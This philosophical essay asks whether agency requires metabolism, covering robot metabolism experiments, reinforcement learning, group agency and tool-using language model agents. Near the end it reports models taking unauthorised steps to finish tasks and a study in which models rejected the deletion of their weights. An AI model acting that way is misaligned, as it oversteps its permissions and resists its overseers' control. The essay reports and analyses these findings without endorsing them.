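In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, including the Columbia University roboticist Hod Lipson, describe robots they built that take in parts instead of food. They say that a robot has a metabolism if it meets two criteria. It must grow using only its own abilities, with no physical help except from robots made of the same components. It must also receive nothing from outside except energy and material, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

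The robots are built from bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams and has motors that can extend it from 28 to 43 centimetres. A swivelling magnet at each end lets it attach to other bars from many angles. In the main experiment, six bars crawled together on a carpeted course, three forming a triangle and three a star. These joined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded up against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

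Wyder and colleagues timed four of these robots on a ten-degree downhill slope. They reported speeds in body lengths per crawling cycle, which convert as follows:

| Robot | Bars | Average speed (cm per minute) | How it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 1 | 9.7 | Forwards and backwards |
| Triangle | 3 | 2.3 | Around obstacles |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 10.9 | Onto obstacles, by toppling |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 7 | 18.2 | As above, but faster |

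The tetrahedron moved about 66.5 per cent faster with the walking stick, though its speed varied a lot from one cycle to the next. Growing did not always make a robot faster, since the triangle was much slower than a single bar.

The robots could also replace a part. When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts, pulls in its magnets and drops off. In one demonstration, a tetrahedron latched onto a fresh bar and dropped a dead one, which rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron then toppled twice to get into position and picked up the replacement.

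A person at a keyboard controlled the robots in all of these physical experiments, either by moving individual bars or by starting prewritten movement sequences. The team made 37 attempts at the fold into a tetrahedron while they adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the robot first succeeded on the sixth try. In another experiment, one robot lifted parts of a second robot to help it form a tetrahedron. The team tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement worked three times in ten.

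To see how much the operator contributed, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat shape appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, but no tetrahedron did. They argue that one would have formed eventually, so the bars could "grow" even by acting at random. But if the chance of a tetrahedron in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 runs is

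(1 − *p*)<sup>2,000</sup>

which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0015. The result is therefore compatible with one success in every 670 runs, or nine days of continuous crawling, and equally with something far rarer.

The two criteria for robot metabolism rule out physical support from outside, but they allow an operator to control the robot from a keyboard. They describe what a body can do and leave open who decides what it does. On Frankfurt's account, the operator was guiding these movements, so the experiments are evidence about a new kind of body but not a new kind of agent.

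### Collecting energy, managing it and rebuilding

Each bar runs on its own small removable batteries, which people charge. A robot that picks up a charged bar therefore gains energy as well as a part, much as an animal gets both energy and building material from a meal. The EcoBots and the Truss Link robots imitate different parts of metabolism. A bacterium collects energy, regulates its use, and rebuilds the parts that collect it, and it helps to consider these three abilities separately.

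| System | Does it collect energy? | Does it regulate the use of energy? | Does it rebuild the parts that collect energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar calculator | Yes | No | No |
| EcoBot-III | Yes, through its bacteria | A little, by storing charge for bursts of activity | No, although the bacteria rebuild themselves |
| Truss Link robot | Only by picking up charged bars | A little, by dropping bars with low batteries | No, although it can swap in a ready-made bar |
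| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An engineer can give a robot any of these abilities without the others. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger manages its energy well but can't repair its charging contacts. A factory robot might build solar panels while running on mains electricity.

The philosopher Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, drew similar distinctions when she asked whether artificial creatures could be alive. She described three senses of "metabolism", each more demanding than the one before:

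- **Energy dependence.** The system needs energy to exist and to go on existing. Even creatures that exist only in software meet this condition, because they vanish when somebody pulls the plug.
- **An individual energy supply.** The system has or collects a limited amount of energy, spends it on its activities, and has to stop when it runs out.
- **Bodily self-maintenance.** The system uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body. It also stores energy and budgets it between repair and behaviour, which takes a complex set of interlocking chemical processes.

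Boden's example of a machine with an individual energy supply is a pair of robots called Elmer and Elsie, which Grey Walter described in 1950. These "tortoises" moved around the floor and occasionally interrupted what they were doing to recharge their batteries. EcoBots and Truss Link robots also have metabolism in the sense of an individual energy supply, but not in the sense of bodily self-maintenance. Truss Link robots come closer to self-maintenance in one respect, since they turn material from their surroundings into parts of themselves. However, they only rearrange finished bars, whereas a cell makes the molecules it consists of.

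A simulated metabolism does not meet the condition of self-maintenance either. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, animals called norns had 255 virtual chemicals, which modelled digestion, hormones and immunity. Boden admired the design but noted that it contained no actual glucose. She also held that robots like Walter's do not strictly have bodies, because a body is something that a metabolism creates and maintains. By this standard, an artificial hand isn't a living part of its owner, however well the owner controls it.

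Yet picking up a cup with an artificial hand is an action, so the part that moves need not metabolise, although the person does. Boden was defining life, so her argument counts against robots being agents only if agents must be alive.

### Does an autonomous system have to be alive?

Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana developed the theory that living things are self-producing systems. Varela thought that autonomy was broader than life. In his view, cells are autonomous because they produce their own chemical components, but another kind of system could be autonomous if its processes sustained one another in a similar way. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024) develops this idea using Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency (individuality, asymmetry and normativity), none of which explicitly requires a system to be alive.

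Tomczyk applies the three conditions to a person working closely with a device, such as a smartphone. She argues that if the person and the device continually affect each other while solving a problem, they form one system that can meet all three. The system as a whole is not alive, since only the person is. She thinks that some groups of people can be agents too, and that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever made one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

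Her examples are not enough to support this conclusion. She acknowledges that when a person and a phone form a system, the person supplies the goals and the initiative, and that living members do the same for groups. If a system is an agent only because one of its parts is already an agent, we can learn little from it about whether something with no living parts could be one.

An EcoBot is an interesting case for her approach because its living parts are bacteria. Together, the robot and its bacteria draw energy from food and include something that can die. But the bacteria don't steer the robot. EcoBot-I and EcoBot-II moved towards light because their designers connected light sensors to motors, and they would have done so even if it had led them away from food. The bacteria had a norm of their own, but nothing made the robot's movement serve it. An engineer could change this by letting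 the state of the bacteria control where the robot goes, as metabolism controlled swimming in the cells that Egbert and colleagues simulated. The combined system would then be a better candidate for agency, though it still couldn't repair its hardware.

### Hossaini's warning about energy-seeking machines

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Ali Hossaini (2025) argues that people who fear superintelligent machines are worrying about the wrong thing, because intelligence doesn't by itself motivate anything, and evolution produced agents long before it produced intelligent ones. The essay was his answer to Randolph Kent, a fellow at the London think tank RUSI, who asked him in 2016 whether AI might become hostile. It appeared in the *RUSI Journal* in 2019 with two replies by biologists, and Hossaini republished all three in a special issue of a biology journal in 2025.

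Hossaini defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. He bases his account of how organisms get it on Kauffman, who required an agent to reproduce and carry out work cycles. Bacteria capture energy and use it to maintain and copy themselves, so they have interests of their own, while today's machines pursue goals that people assign. But he thinks engineers could change this by accident. He cites a 1998 experiment in which a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if a machine like that could also produce its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without being intelligent, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

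Smallpox is an awkward example for him because it is a virus, and he says viruses are inert outside cells and not alive. The example suggests that something can spread and do enormous damage without being an agent. His warning still holds, since self-reproducing machines would be dangerous whatever we called them, but the danger would come from their ability to copy themselves and not necessarily from agency.

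Hossaini proposes technical standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment. He also proposes energy audits of digital systems to look for unusual flows of energy and information that might reveal an agent emerging on the internet. He compares these audits to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence by radio.

### Materials and history

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) reply in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency. They accept the organisational account and add two requirements.

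One concerns history, since every organism comes from an earlier organism and belongs to a lineage shaped by evolution, while a flame can start wherever conditions are right. The other concerns materials. Soto and Sonnenschein argue that what a cell does is inseparable from its particular proteins, membranes and DNA, whereas a hammer can be steel or brass and still drive nails, and software can move from one computer to another. They conclude that agency, too, is inseparable from the materials of living things, and that any agency a machine seems to have really belongs to the people who made it.

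The origin of life is a problem for the requirement about history. The earliest cells had no parent cells, so they would not have been agents, although their immediate descendants might have been, even if the two were physically alike. Even if agency came gradually as the lineage lengthened, it would be hard to explain why a cell assembled by chemists, identical to a natural one and swimming beside it towards the same food, was doing something different.

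The argument from materials doesn't justify the step from how agency occurs in nature to how it must occur. For most of history, only living kidneys cleaned people's blood, but dialysis machines now do some of that work. Agency may be more like digestion, which needs particular chemical reactions, than like filtering, but that needs a separate argument. Closure of constraints, which Soto and Sonnenschein use to explain how organisms maintain themselves, doesn't specify what a system's parts must be made of.

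Soto and Sonnenschein's more convincing point is that no AI system can generate its own hardware. The Truss Link robots are not a counterexample, because people made each bar from more than $200 worth of components. Soto and Sonnenschein also ask whether the machine or its maker would judge if an artificial agent had succeeded. If only the maker could judge this, the goal would still be derived.

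### Chance and choice

In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), the physiologists Raymond and Denis Noble agree with Hossaini that agency matters more than intelligence, but they think agency depends on how organisms use chance. Their model is the immune system. When an unfamiliar germ invades, the body needs an antibody whose shape fits it. Certain immune cells respond by greatly increasing the mutation rate in a small region of their antibody genes. This produces many random variants, but the result isn't random because the body then multiplies those that fit.

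The Nobles suggest that organisms make choices in a similar way:

1. The organism faces a problem for which it has no automatic response.
2. Random processes, which in animals include the opening and closing of channels in nerve cells, generate possible responses.
3. The organism compares these with the problem and picks one that fits well enough.

On this theory a choice can be rational and unpredictable. Someone who knew the problem could understand the choice afterwards but not predict it beforehand, because no one can predict which options chance will produce. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a choice is undetermined from the chooser's point of view until they make it, even if an observer could later see that physical causes had fixed it. The Nobles go further and think that if events could run again from the same starting point, the person might choose differently.

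The Nobles compare agency to poker rather than chess. A chess bishop can only move diagonally, but a buffalo watching a lion has to guess which way it will turn, while the lion guesses what the buffalo expects. Similarly, a person such as Jack may go up the hill for water or because he loves Jill, and what he does depends partly on what he thinks she will do. According to the Nobles, the most an algorithm can do is include an instruction to spin a wheel of chance in certain circumstances. A program with such an instruction would still be a tool, because people put the randomness there and the program did not develop it. An artificial agent would have to harness chance as organisms do, at many levels from molecules to societies. The Nobles think building one would be difficult but not impossible, and that the result might count as alive.

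The Nobles' theory describes some behaviour well, and the random tumbles of *E. coli* fit part of it. But many computer programs also generate random options, test them against a problem and keep the best. Programs have also beaten leading poker professionals, partly by randomising their play. The Nobles can answer that poker has fixed rules, and that such programs use chance at only one level. It isn't clear, however, why more levels would turn a tool into an agent.

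The Nobles' remaining point is about where the randomness came from. Nobody designed the immune system's way of producing mutations, but animals inherit it. If an inherited mechanism can be an organism's own, the Nobles need to explain why a designed one can't be a machine's own. On the organisational account, the mechanism is the organism's own because the organism builds and maintains it, but that answer relies on self-maintenance, not chance.

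Unpredictability also seems a poor test of agency. The Nobles say that an entirely predictable AI could not be an agent. But John, the law-abiding driver in their own example, always stops at red lights, and he is an agent each time he brakes, even though his friends could predict every stop.

### Could an energy audit detect an agent?

Hossaini wants a test based on something engineers can measure, which is an advantage over guessing a machine's motives. But a machine can draw power without metabolising it, and an electricity meter records only how much energy enters a building, not whether a machine inside uses any of it to maintain itself. A two-kilowatt heater and a two-kilowatt robot that repaired its own parts would add the same amount to the meter reading in an hour.

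An audit would therefore raise many false alarms. For example, criminals sometimes hide programs on other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Such a program takes electricity without permission and may copy itself to other machines, but the money goes to the criminals, who chose the program's goal. Suppose that one digital system in a million has become an agent, and that an audit flags 99 per cent of agents and only 0.1 per cent of everything else. Among a million systems, even this accurate audit would flag about 1,000 that were not agents and probably the one that was.

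An audit could also miss agents. If a company paid for all the electricity an artificial agent used, its supply would not look unusual. An EcoBot that gathers energy from flies would not appear on an electricity bill.

Investigators could reduce a machine's power supply and see whether it gave up some activities to protect others, looked for another source, or repaired the parts that collected energy. Such a test could reveal regulation that an audit of quantities alone cannot show. Investigators would also need to find out whether a designer had programmed these responses. *Azospirillum brasilense* passed a somewhat similar test when experimenters blocked its use of one food.

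The proposed limit on harvesting energy makes more sense as a safety measure than as a way to prevent agency. A machine that depends on a socket is easier to switch off, whether or not it is an agent. But Hossaini describes taking energy directly from the environment as if it were the same as autocatalysis, in which a system helps to produce more of itself. A solar calculator takes energy from its environment without helping to produce more calculators. A rule aimed at machines that build copies of themselves would address his main worry without banning solar-powered weather stations.

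### Artificial hunger

Other writers regard AI's lack of a need for energy as a defect to correct. Macrine (2026), in *Beyond the Engine*, says that language models, programs trained to produce text, have no intrinsic stake in their own survival. *AGI Needs Hunger* (2026) argues that current AI systems lack motivation because their goals are set from outside, whereas a living thing must keep acting to stay alive. It says that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as versatile as a person, would need a similar internal pressure from scarce energy, or "artificial hunger", to have real agency, direct its own learning and be conscious. *Energentic Intelligence* (2025) likewise proposes machines that act to stay powered rather than to complete tasks.

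In *Metabolic Self-Organization*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Li tries the idea on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each token the model produces (a word or piece of a word) uses up part of a finite energy budget. Li hypothesizes that being vulnerable to running out of energy could help bring about agency. The energy in this budget is variational free energy, a statistical quantity that cannot power a computer.

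A simple version of such a budget works like this:

new budget = old budget − cost of activity + reward

Suppose a program starts with 100 units, loses one for each word it writes, gains 20 for each correct answer, and stops at zero. It will do better if it learns to give short, correct answers. But a programmer can remove the danger of stopping by typing in a million extra units, which changes nothing about the computer's electricity. If the programmer deletes the rule about stopping, the program can carry on at minus 500 units.

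Hunger in animals is also a signal, and it can be wrong. A drug can make a starving rat lose its appetite, or make a well-fed rat eat. But the starving rat will still die if it doesn't eat, because its cells need energy whether or not it feels hungry. The program has no such need apart from the signal, so a programmed scarcity signal can influence what a system does without giving it anything to lose.

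A functionalist may reply that the signal can still play the role of hunger by making some outcomes matter more than others in the program's decisions. If agency depends only on such roles, this could be enough to give the program a goal. But then it is unclear why the goal must concern energy. A strong preference for proving theorems could organise a program's behaviour equally well, and a person whose meals are guaranteed for life can still decide to write a novel. Artificial hunger may therefore be useful on the functional account, but agency doesn't require it, while the organisational account requires something to be really at stake, which a number in memory can't provide. *AGI Needs Hunger* promises predictions that experiments could test, but if hungry programs turned out to learn faster, that would show that scarcity helps learning, not that hunger is necessary or sufficient for agency.

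Connecting the number to a real battery would make the signal accurate, as it was for Walter's tortoises, but a tortoise with a flat battery only stops until somebody charges it. An engineer could make running out of energy a real loss by storing everything a robot had learned in memory that is wiped when the power fails. Failing to find a charger in time would then destroy something the robot's own activity had produced, which is closer to what happens to a starving animal than a counter reaching zero is. But the robot still would not make or repair its memory chips, battery or wheels, so it would not yet be keeping itself in existence the way a bacterium does.

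## Programs that learn from reward

The robots that gather energy don't make or repair most of their own parts, so the organisational account excludes them. The functional account doesn't require this, and its best candidates for agency without metabolism are programs that learn from the results of their outputs.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, compares the problem to that of a newcomer finding her way around London with a map and some trial and error. The reward is only a number that the program receives after each output. Researchers in the field call these programs agents, but the label doesn't show that they act in the full sense.

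### Learning a route through three rooms

Suppose a program steers a robot through a building with three rooms. The hall has a door east to the kitchen and another to the street. The kitchen has a door north to the pantry and another to the garden. The robot can go through each door in only one direction. Each run starts in the hall and ends when the robot enters the pantry or leaves the building. The only reward is 10, for entering the pantry.

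The program starts with no information about where the doors lead. It keeps a table with one number for each door, its estimate of the total reward that will follow from choosing that door. After each move it adjusts the number for the door it has just used, by a rule known as Q-learning:

new value = old value + *α* × (*R* + *γ* × best value in the next room − old value)

*R* is the reward the program has just received. The learning rate *α*, here 0.5, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor *γ*, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. When a run ends there is no next room, so the term for the next room is 0.

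All the values start at 0, and at first the program chooses doors at random. Nothing in the table changes until the robot happens to go through the kitchen into the pantry:

north door, first success: 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5

The east door's value is still 0, because the kitchen doors had no value when the robot went through it. The next time the robot goes east, one of them does:

east door, next run: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

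If the robot then goes north again, that door's value rises to 7.5, and on the following run the east door's value rises to

2.25 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5

After many runs, the north door's value approaches 10 and the east door's approaches 9. Going east never brings an immediate reward, so its value rises only because of where it leads.

Suppose that leaving by the street door brings a reward of 3. A program that learned only which move brings the largest immediate reward would always leave by the street door. This program, provided it sometimes tries both doors, learns to go east, because the east door's value is 9 and the street door's is 3. If someone then removes the reward from the pantry, the east door's value over the next four runs is 9, 6.75, 4.5 and 2.8. On the next run, the program chooses the street door. By contrast, a thermostat would keep switching on its heater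 even if the heater had begun to cool the room.

### Butlin's argument

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that programs that learn from reward are agents in a minimal sense. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. For example, when a bird pecks at a red pellet and finds it tasty, its brain comes to link pecking with the visual state that red pellets produce. The link forms partly because that state occurs when red pellets are present, so the state now serves the bird as a sign of them. A thermostat's low reading also occurs when a room is cold, but the thermostat did not learn to link that reading to the heater, because its maker built the link in.

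Butlin thinks Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. During training it received a photograph, assigned a probability to each category, and then received the correct label, which it used to adjust its connections. It developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas and produced the output "panda", just as the bird learned to peck at red pellets. Yet Butlin argues that AlexNet is not an agent because, like a heart, it has a function but does not pursue a goal.

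The difference, in his view, is that AlexNet's answers have no effect on which photograph comes next, and its training would take no account of such effects if there were any. He therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It has come to give certain outputs in response to certain inputs, through a process that involves learning.
2. That process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole series of exchanges with the environment.

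The three-room program meets both. So does DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Butlin's other cases show how the conditions work together:

| System | Does it learn? | Does the process take account of what outputs lead to? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| Planner that receives a complete model of its environment from a programmer | No | Yes | No |
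| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Yes | No, since its choices don't change its situation | Generally not |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlexNet runs on electricity, computes, and changes what is on a screen. If Butlin is right that it is not an agent, then energy, computation and thin action are not enough for agency. Butlin's account does allow machines to be agents.

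Butlin's view also implies that a thermostat could be an agent. Suppose a thermostat receives a reward for every minute that a room is warm after seven in the morning, and loses some of it for using fuel. If it learns over a winter to start heating at half past five, it would meet both conditions. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the conditions, but the usual reasons for excluding thermostats apply less well to this one, since nobody set its starting time.

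### Programs that have stopped learning

Engineers often stop a program's training once it performs well enough. If they stopped updating the three-room program's table, the robot would keep going to the pantry long after the reward was gone.

Butlin prefers to define an agent as whatever performs actions, where an output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it. On this view, a program becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one when the training stops. If being an agent instead meant having the capacity to learn from consequences, freezing the table would end the program's agency, and an untrained program that chose doors at random would already be an agent.

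Cases of severe amnesia partly support his view. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories can still make a cup of tea. But that person would also notice that the kettle was empty and fill it, whereas the frozen table cannot detect an empty pantry.

Some programs keep more of this flexibility. Butlin describes R-Max, which learns where each move leads and what reward to expect there, then looks several moves ahead before choosing. If engineers froze what it had learned, it would still work out the consequences of its options each time. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. By that standard, the three-room program seems not to be an agent even while it is learning, because its table records how good each door is but not where it leads. A frozen R-Max and the planner that Butlin excludes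 could both qualify. Functionalists who agree that metabolism is unnecessary can therefore still disagree about which programs are agents.

Butlin's emphasis on history raises a further difficulty. Suppose an engineer trains a second program as AlexNet was trained, by giving it the correct door for each room, until it makes exactly the same choices as the frozen program. Butlin holds that this mimic is not an agent, because its own training took no account of consequences. Now suppose the engineer also copies the frozen table onto another computer. The copy has never learned anything, yet it would be odd to say that copying a file destroys agency. If the copy is an agent because its values trace back to learning from consequences, then the same reasoning applies to the mimic, whose choices trace back to the same learning. Butlin could answer that the copy preserves the states that learning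 shaped, while the mimic only reproduces the behaviour.

He accepts that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have no history. But Soto and Sonnenschein's requirement that an agent belong to a lineage faced a similar problem with a cell assembled by chemists. History explains how a system came to behave as it does, but it is harder to see why history should determine whether the system is acting now.

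### Firms and states

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent without mentioning either history or metabolism. In his view an agent needs:

- states that represent how things are
- states that motivate it, by encoding how it would like things to be
- a capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some goes to the kitchen. The three-room program records which room the robot is in, ranks the doors, and controls the wheels. It is less clear whether ranking doors amounts to wanting anything. On a lenient reading, even a thermostat has one state that represents the temperature and another that represents its target. List treats successful prediction as evidence that a system has beliefs and goals, whereas Dennett holds that being predictable in this way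 is what having them consists in.

List argues that agency can have biological, electronic or social "hardware", and gives firms, courts, churches and states as examples of the social kind. Economists explain what a firm does by attributing goals and beliefs to it, and political scientists do the same for states. List argues that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or to workers who go on strike together, because we can explain what they do by mentioning only the individuals.

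An organisation can also reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose a company's rules say that it will build a factory if a majority of its three directors answer yes to each of three questions:

| | Is demand high enough? | Are costs low enough? | Will the permit be granted? | Should the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
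| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three directors oppose the factory because each thinks that one requirement is missing, yet the company builds it. The company's decision is therefore not simply that of one of its members.

A company takes in money and replaces its staff and machines, which resembles self-maintenance, but it has no metabolism apart from that of the people in it. If companies are agents, an agent does not need a metabolism of its own.

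The obvious reply is that companies consist of organisms. List acknowledges in a footnote that people make up group agents, whereas they typically only design and deploy AI systems. The case of a person working with a smartphone had the same weakness, since the person supplied the goals. The factory vote is a better case because no single director supplied the company's decision, but the directors still supplied every judgement behind it. Companies therefore count against the claim that every agent has its own metabolism, but not against the weaker claim that every agent has living parts. Replacing the directors with voting programs would remove the living parts, but people who deny that programs can be agents would probably also deny that the resulting company was an agent.

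### Whose goal is the reward?

Somebody chose to put the reward in the pantry, so one might say the goal belongs to that person and not to the program. Horibe and Suzuki take this view of learning systems in general. One of their examples is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and then reconstruct them. They grant that the network forms its own internal summaries, but they don't class it with organisms because people gave it the objective of reconstructing accurately.

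A mistake by the designer can make the program's goal differ from the designer's. Suppose the designer wants the robot to reach the pantry but types the wrong room number, so the program is rewarded when the robot enters the kitchen. The program learns to go to the kitchen. If someone locks the east door and opens another route, the program will learn the new route to the kitchen after some more trials. It fails by the designer's standard each time it doesn't go to the pantry, but that standard doesn't explain its behavior. A thermostat with its wires swapped also fails to do what its owner wants, but it would not find another way to overheat the room if someone disconnected the heater.

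Butlin thinks the program's goal comes from its history of learning, in which choices persisted because they led to more reward. He accepts that something can persist because of its effects without having a goal or even a function. A leak in a gas hose, for example, may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. But the leak doesn't store information about what follows from poisoning people and change in response, whereas the program does something like this when it learns from the results of choosing doors.

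The designer's error caused the program's goal, just as a correct entry would have. But causing the goal doesn't make it the designer's own. If parents bring up their daughter to love music, her wish to go to a concert is still hers. List makes a related comparison with parents, who help to make their children who they are, though an adult child is a separate agent.

One could object that the woman can come to dislike music, while the program can't change what it is rewarded for. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, though they think nothing in the idea of agency requires this. They add that agents in nature form and change their ultimate goals as well as their plans. Their example of a more independent learner is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and discovered moves that no one had taught it. Even so, it could not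 replace winning with another goal.

Being unable to revise their ultimate goals limits programs that learn from reward, but it doesn't show that they are not agents at all. A bacterium can't revise its ultimate goals either, if it has any, and a spider probably can't. Anyone who counts the bacterium as an agent but not the program has to rely on the organisational account's point about stakes. Nothing happens to the program if it never receives another reward, wherever its goal came from.

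### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

When food arrives, an animal's brain produces the signals that work as rewards. In the three-room example, a separate piece of code checks whether the robot is in the pantry and, if it is, sends the number 10 to the learning program. Whether this reward comes from inside or outside the system depends on whether we count that code as part of the system, even though the computer runs the same way in either case.

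Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this one. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four requirements. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a choice that the requirement doesn't determine. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

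Behaviour alone can't identify a system's goal. One can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Similarly, a reward that is zero whatever happens makes every choice equally good, so any behaviour maximises it. Researchers therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

Adaptation raises a different problem, as the frozen three-room program shows. It still goes east from the hall and north from the kitchen, so its output changes with its input. But it always makes the same choice in the same room. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change, and on where the system ends:

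| Boundary | What counts as adapting | Does the system adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen program | Giving different outputs for different inputs | Yes |
| Frozen program | Changing the rule after experience | No |
| Program together with the engineers who retrain it | Changing the rule after experience | Yes |

The same choices arise for organisms. A swimming *E. coli* cell's response to a given concentration of attractant depends on how many methyl groups its receptors carry, so one can say that experience changes its rule. One can also describe the cell as following a single fixed rule that takes the last few seconds of concentrations as its input. An agent's boundaries can be uncertain in biology too. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* asks what kind of agent an ant colony is, but one could equally treat each ant as the agent.

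Barandiaran and colleagues explain where to draw an agent's boundary, at least for single cells. A bacterium makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which gives researchers a reason to draw the boundary there. They don't have that reason when separating two pieces of code on one computer. The explanation works less well for an ant colony, and it doesn't help researchers decide what counts as adapting.

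Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. Two frames can both be possible without being equally good. The researchers themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to choose between them, and say that they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim. The disagreement about the frozen program disappears once people say what they mean by "adapt". For every observer, the program's outputs vary from room to room while its rule stays the same.

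The remaining choice is which of these facts matters for agency. Someone who excludes the frozen program because its rule doesn't change must also require a changing rule of a bacterium. If the bacterium meets that requirement only because its methyl groups are treated as part of its rule rather than its input, then the three-room program also meets it while it is learning, since its table of values can be treated as part of its rule too.

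## Language models that act through tools

Engineers usually freeze a language model before people use it, much as they might freeze the three-room program's table. A frozen model can still contribute to long and varied work because its output depends on all the text it has just received, which can include a request, notes on earlier steps and the results of commands. Developers have built such models into systems that write and run code, search the web and place orders, and they call these systems agents. The systems have usable energy, perform computations and change things outside themselves, so they are a demanding test of the claim that these three together are enough for agency.

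### From predicted text to commands

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible reply. A program then draws a reply at random according to those probabilities. In practice, the program builds the reply one word or piece of a word at a time, adding each one to the text from which the model predicts the next.

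*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates training with the words "Elephants don't play", where the next word in the training text is "chess". An untrained model might rate "purple" as the most likely next word. The training procedure measures this error, calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, would reduce it, and makes those changes. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers then train models further, for example by having people rate replies and making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Some models also generate long chains of reasoning during training, and a second program rewards the better chains.

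The remaining part is an ordinary program called a harness or scaffold. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define the whole system as a language model plus a harness. Suppose that a shop owner asks such a system to find out why her website charges some customers twice:

1. The harness gives the model her request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools.
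2. The model produces text that includes a command to open the payment code.
3. The harness recognises the command, runs it, and adds the contents of the file to the text.
4. The model produces a command to change one line and test the website.
5. The harness runs this too and adds the results. If the test fails, the cycle continues.

The model itself only turns text into more text. The harness connects that text to the website.

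This cycle can continue without a person guiding each step. The applications that van Duijn and colleagues cover include coding, medical diagnosis, share trading and scientific research. They also note that these systems struggle when a task requires them to keep track of positions in space for a long time. Length is a difficulty in itself, because small errors add up. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance of getting through 50 steps without one is

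0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36

A system that tests its work can do better, since it may find and repair a mistake before going on.

Developers have reported that language models with access to tools sometimes take unauthorised steps to complete a task, so their outputs can do serious harm. A landslide can also do serious harm, so serious effects are evidence of action only in the thin sense.

### Which part would be the agent?

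The weights are a file of numbers that does nothing while stored on a disk. The same weights can also serve thousands of people at once. If the weights were the agent, and a buyer and a seller both used them to bargain over a car, the same agent would be bargaining for both sides.

A single run of the system is a better candidate because it has one task and one history. It may last only a few minutes, but a short life doesn't rule out agency, since an adult mayfly may live for less than a day. However, a run can't do anything without the harness and its tools, which suggests that the candidate is the model, harness and tools together while they are working.

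Several recent papers support looking at the whole arrangement rather than the model alone. *SIA* (2026) treats the model as one component of an agent, alongside its standing instructions and the code that passes on its commands. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise places an agent's identity at the level of the scaffold, the software around the model. A stored privacy rule, for example, affects the agent only when the scaffold puts it into the current text, retrieves a document that contains it or switches on a matching setting. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, on evidence it presents as preliminary, that the answers a model gives without a scaffold may be a poor guide to what it does inside one, where its inputs are longer and more complex.

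Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because its answer depends on its training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained some models to identify with their weights, others with a single instance, and others with a larger system made up of their weights, tools and memory. Models trained to identify with the larger system rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. Four of the five models tested did so less often than when they were trained to identify with their weights alone. The training text for the larger system also described the hardware as peripheral, whereas an organisational theorist would start with the hardware because it is the part that wears out.

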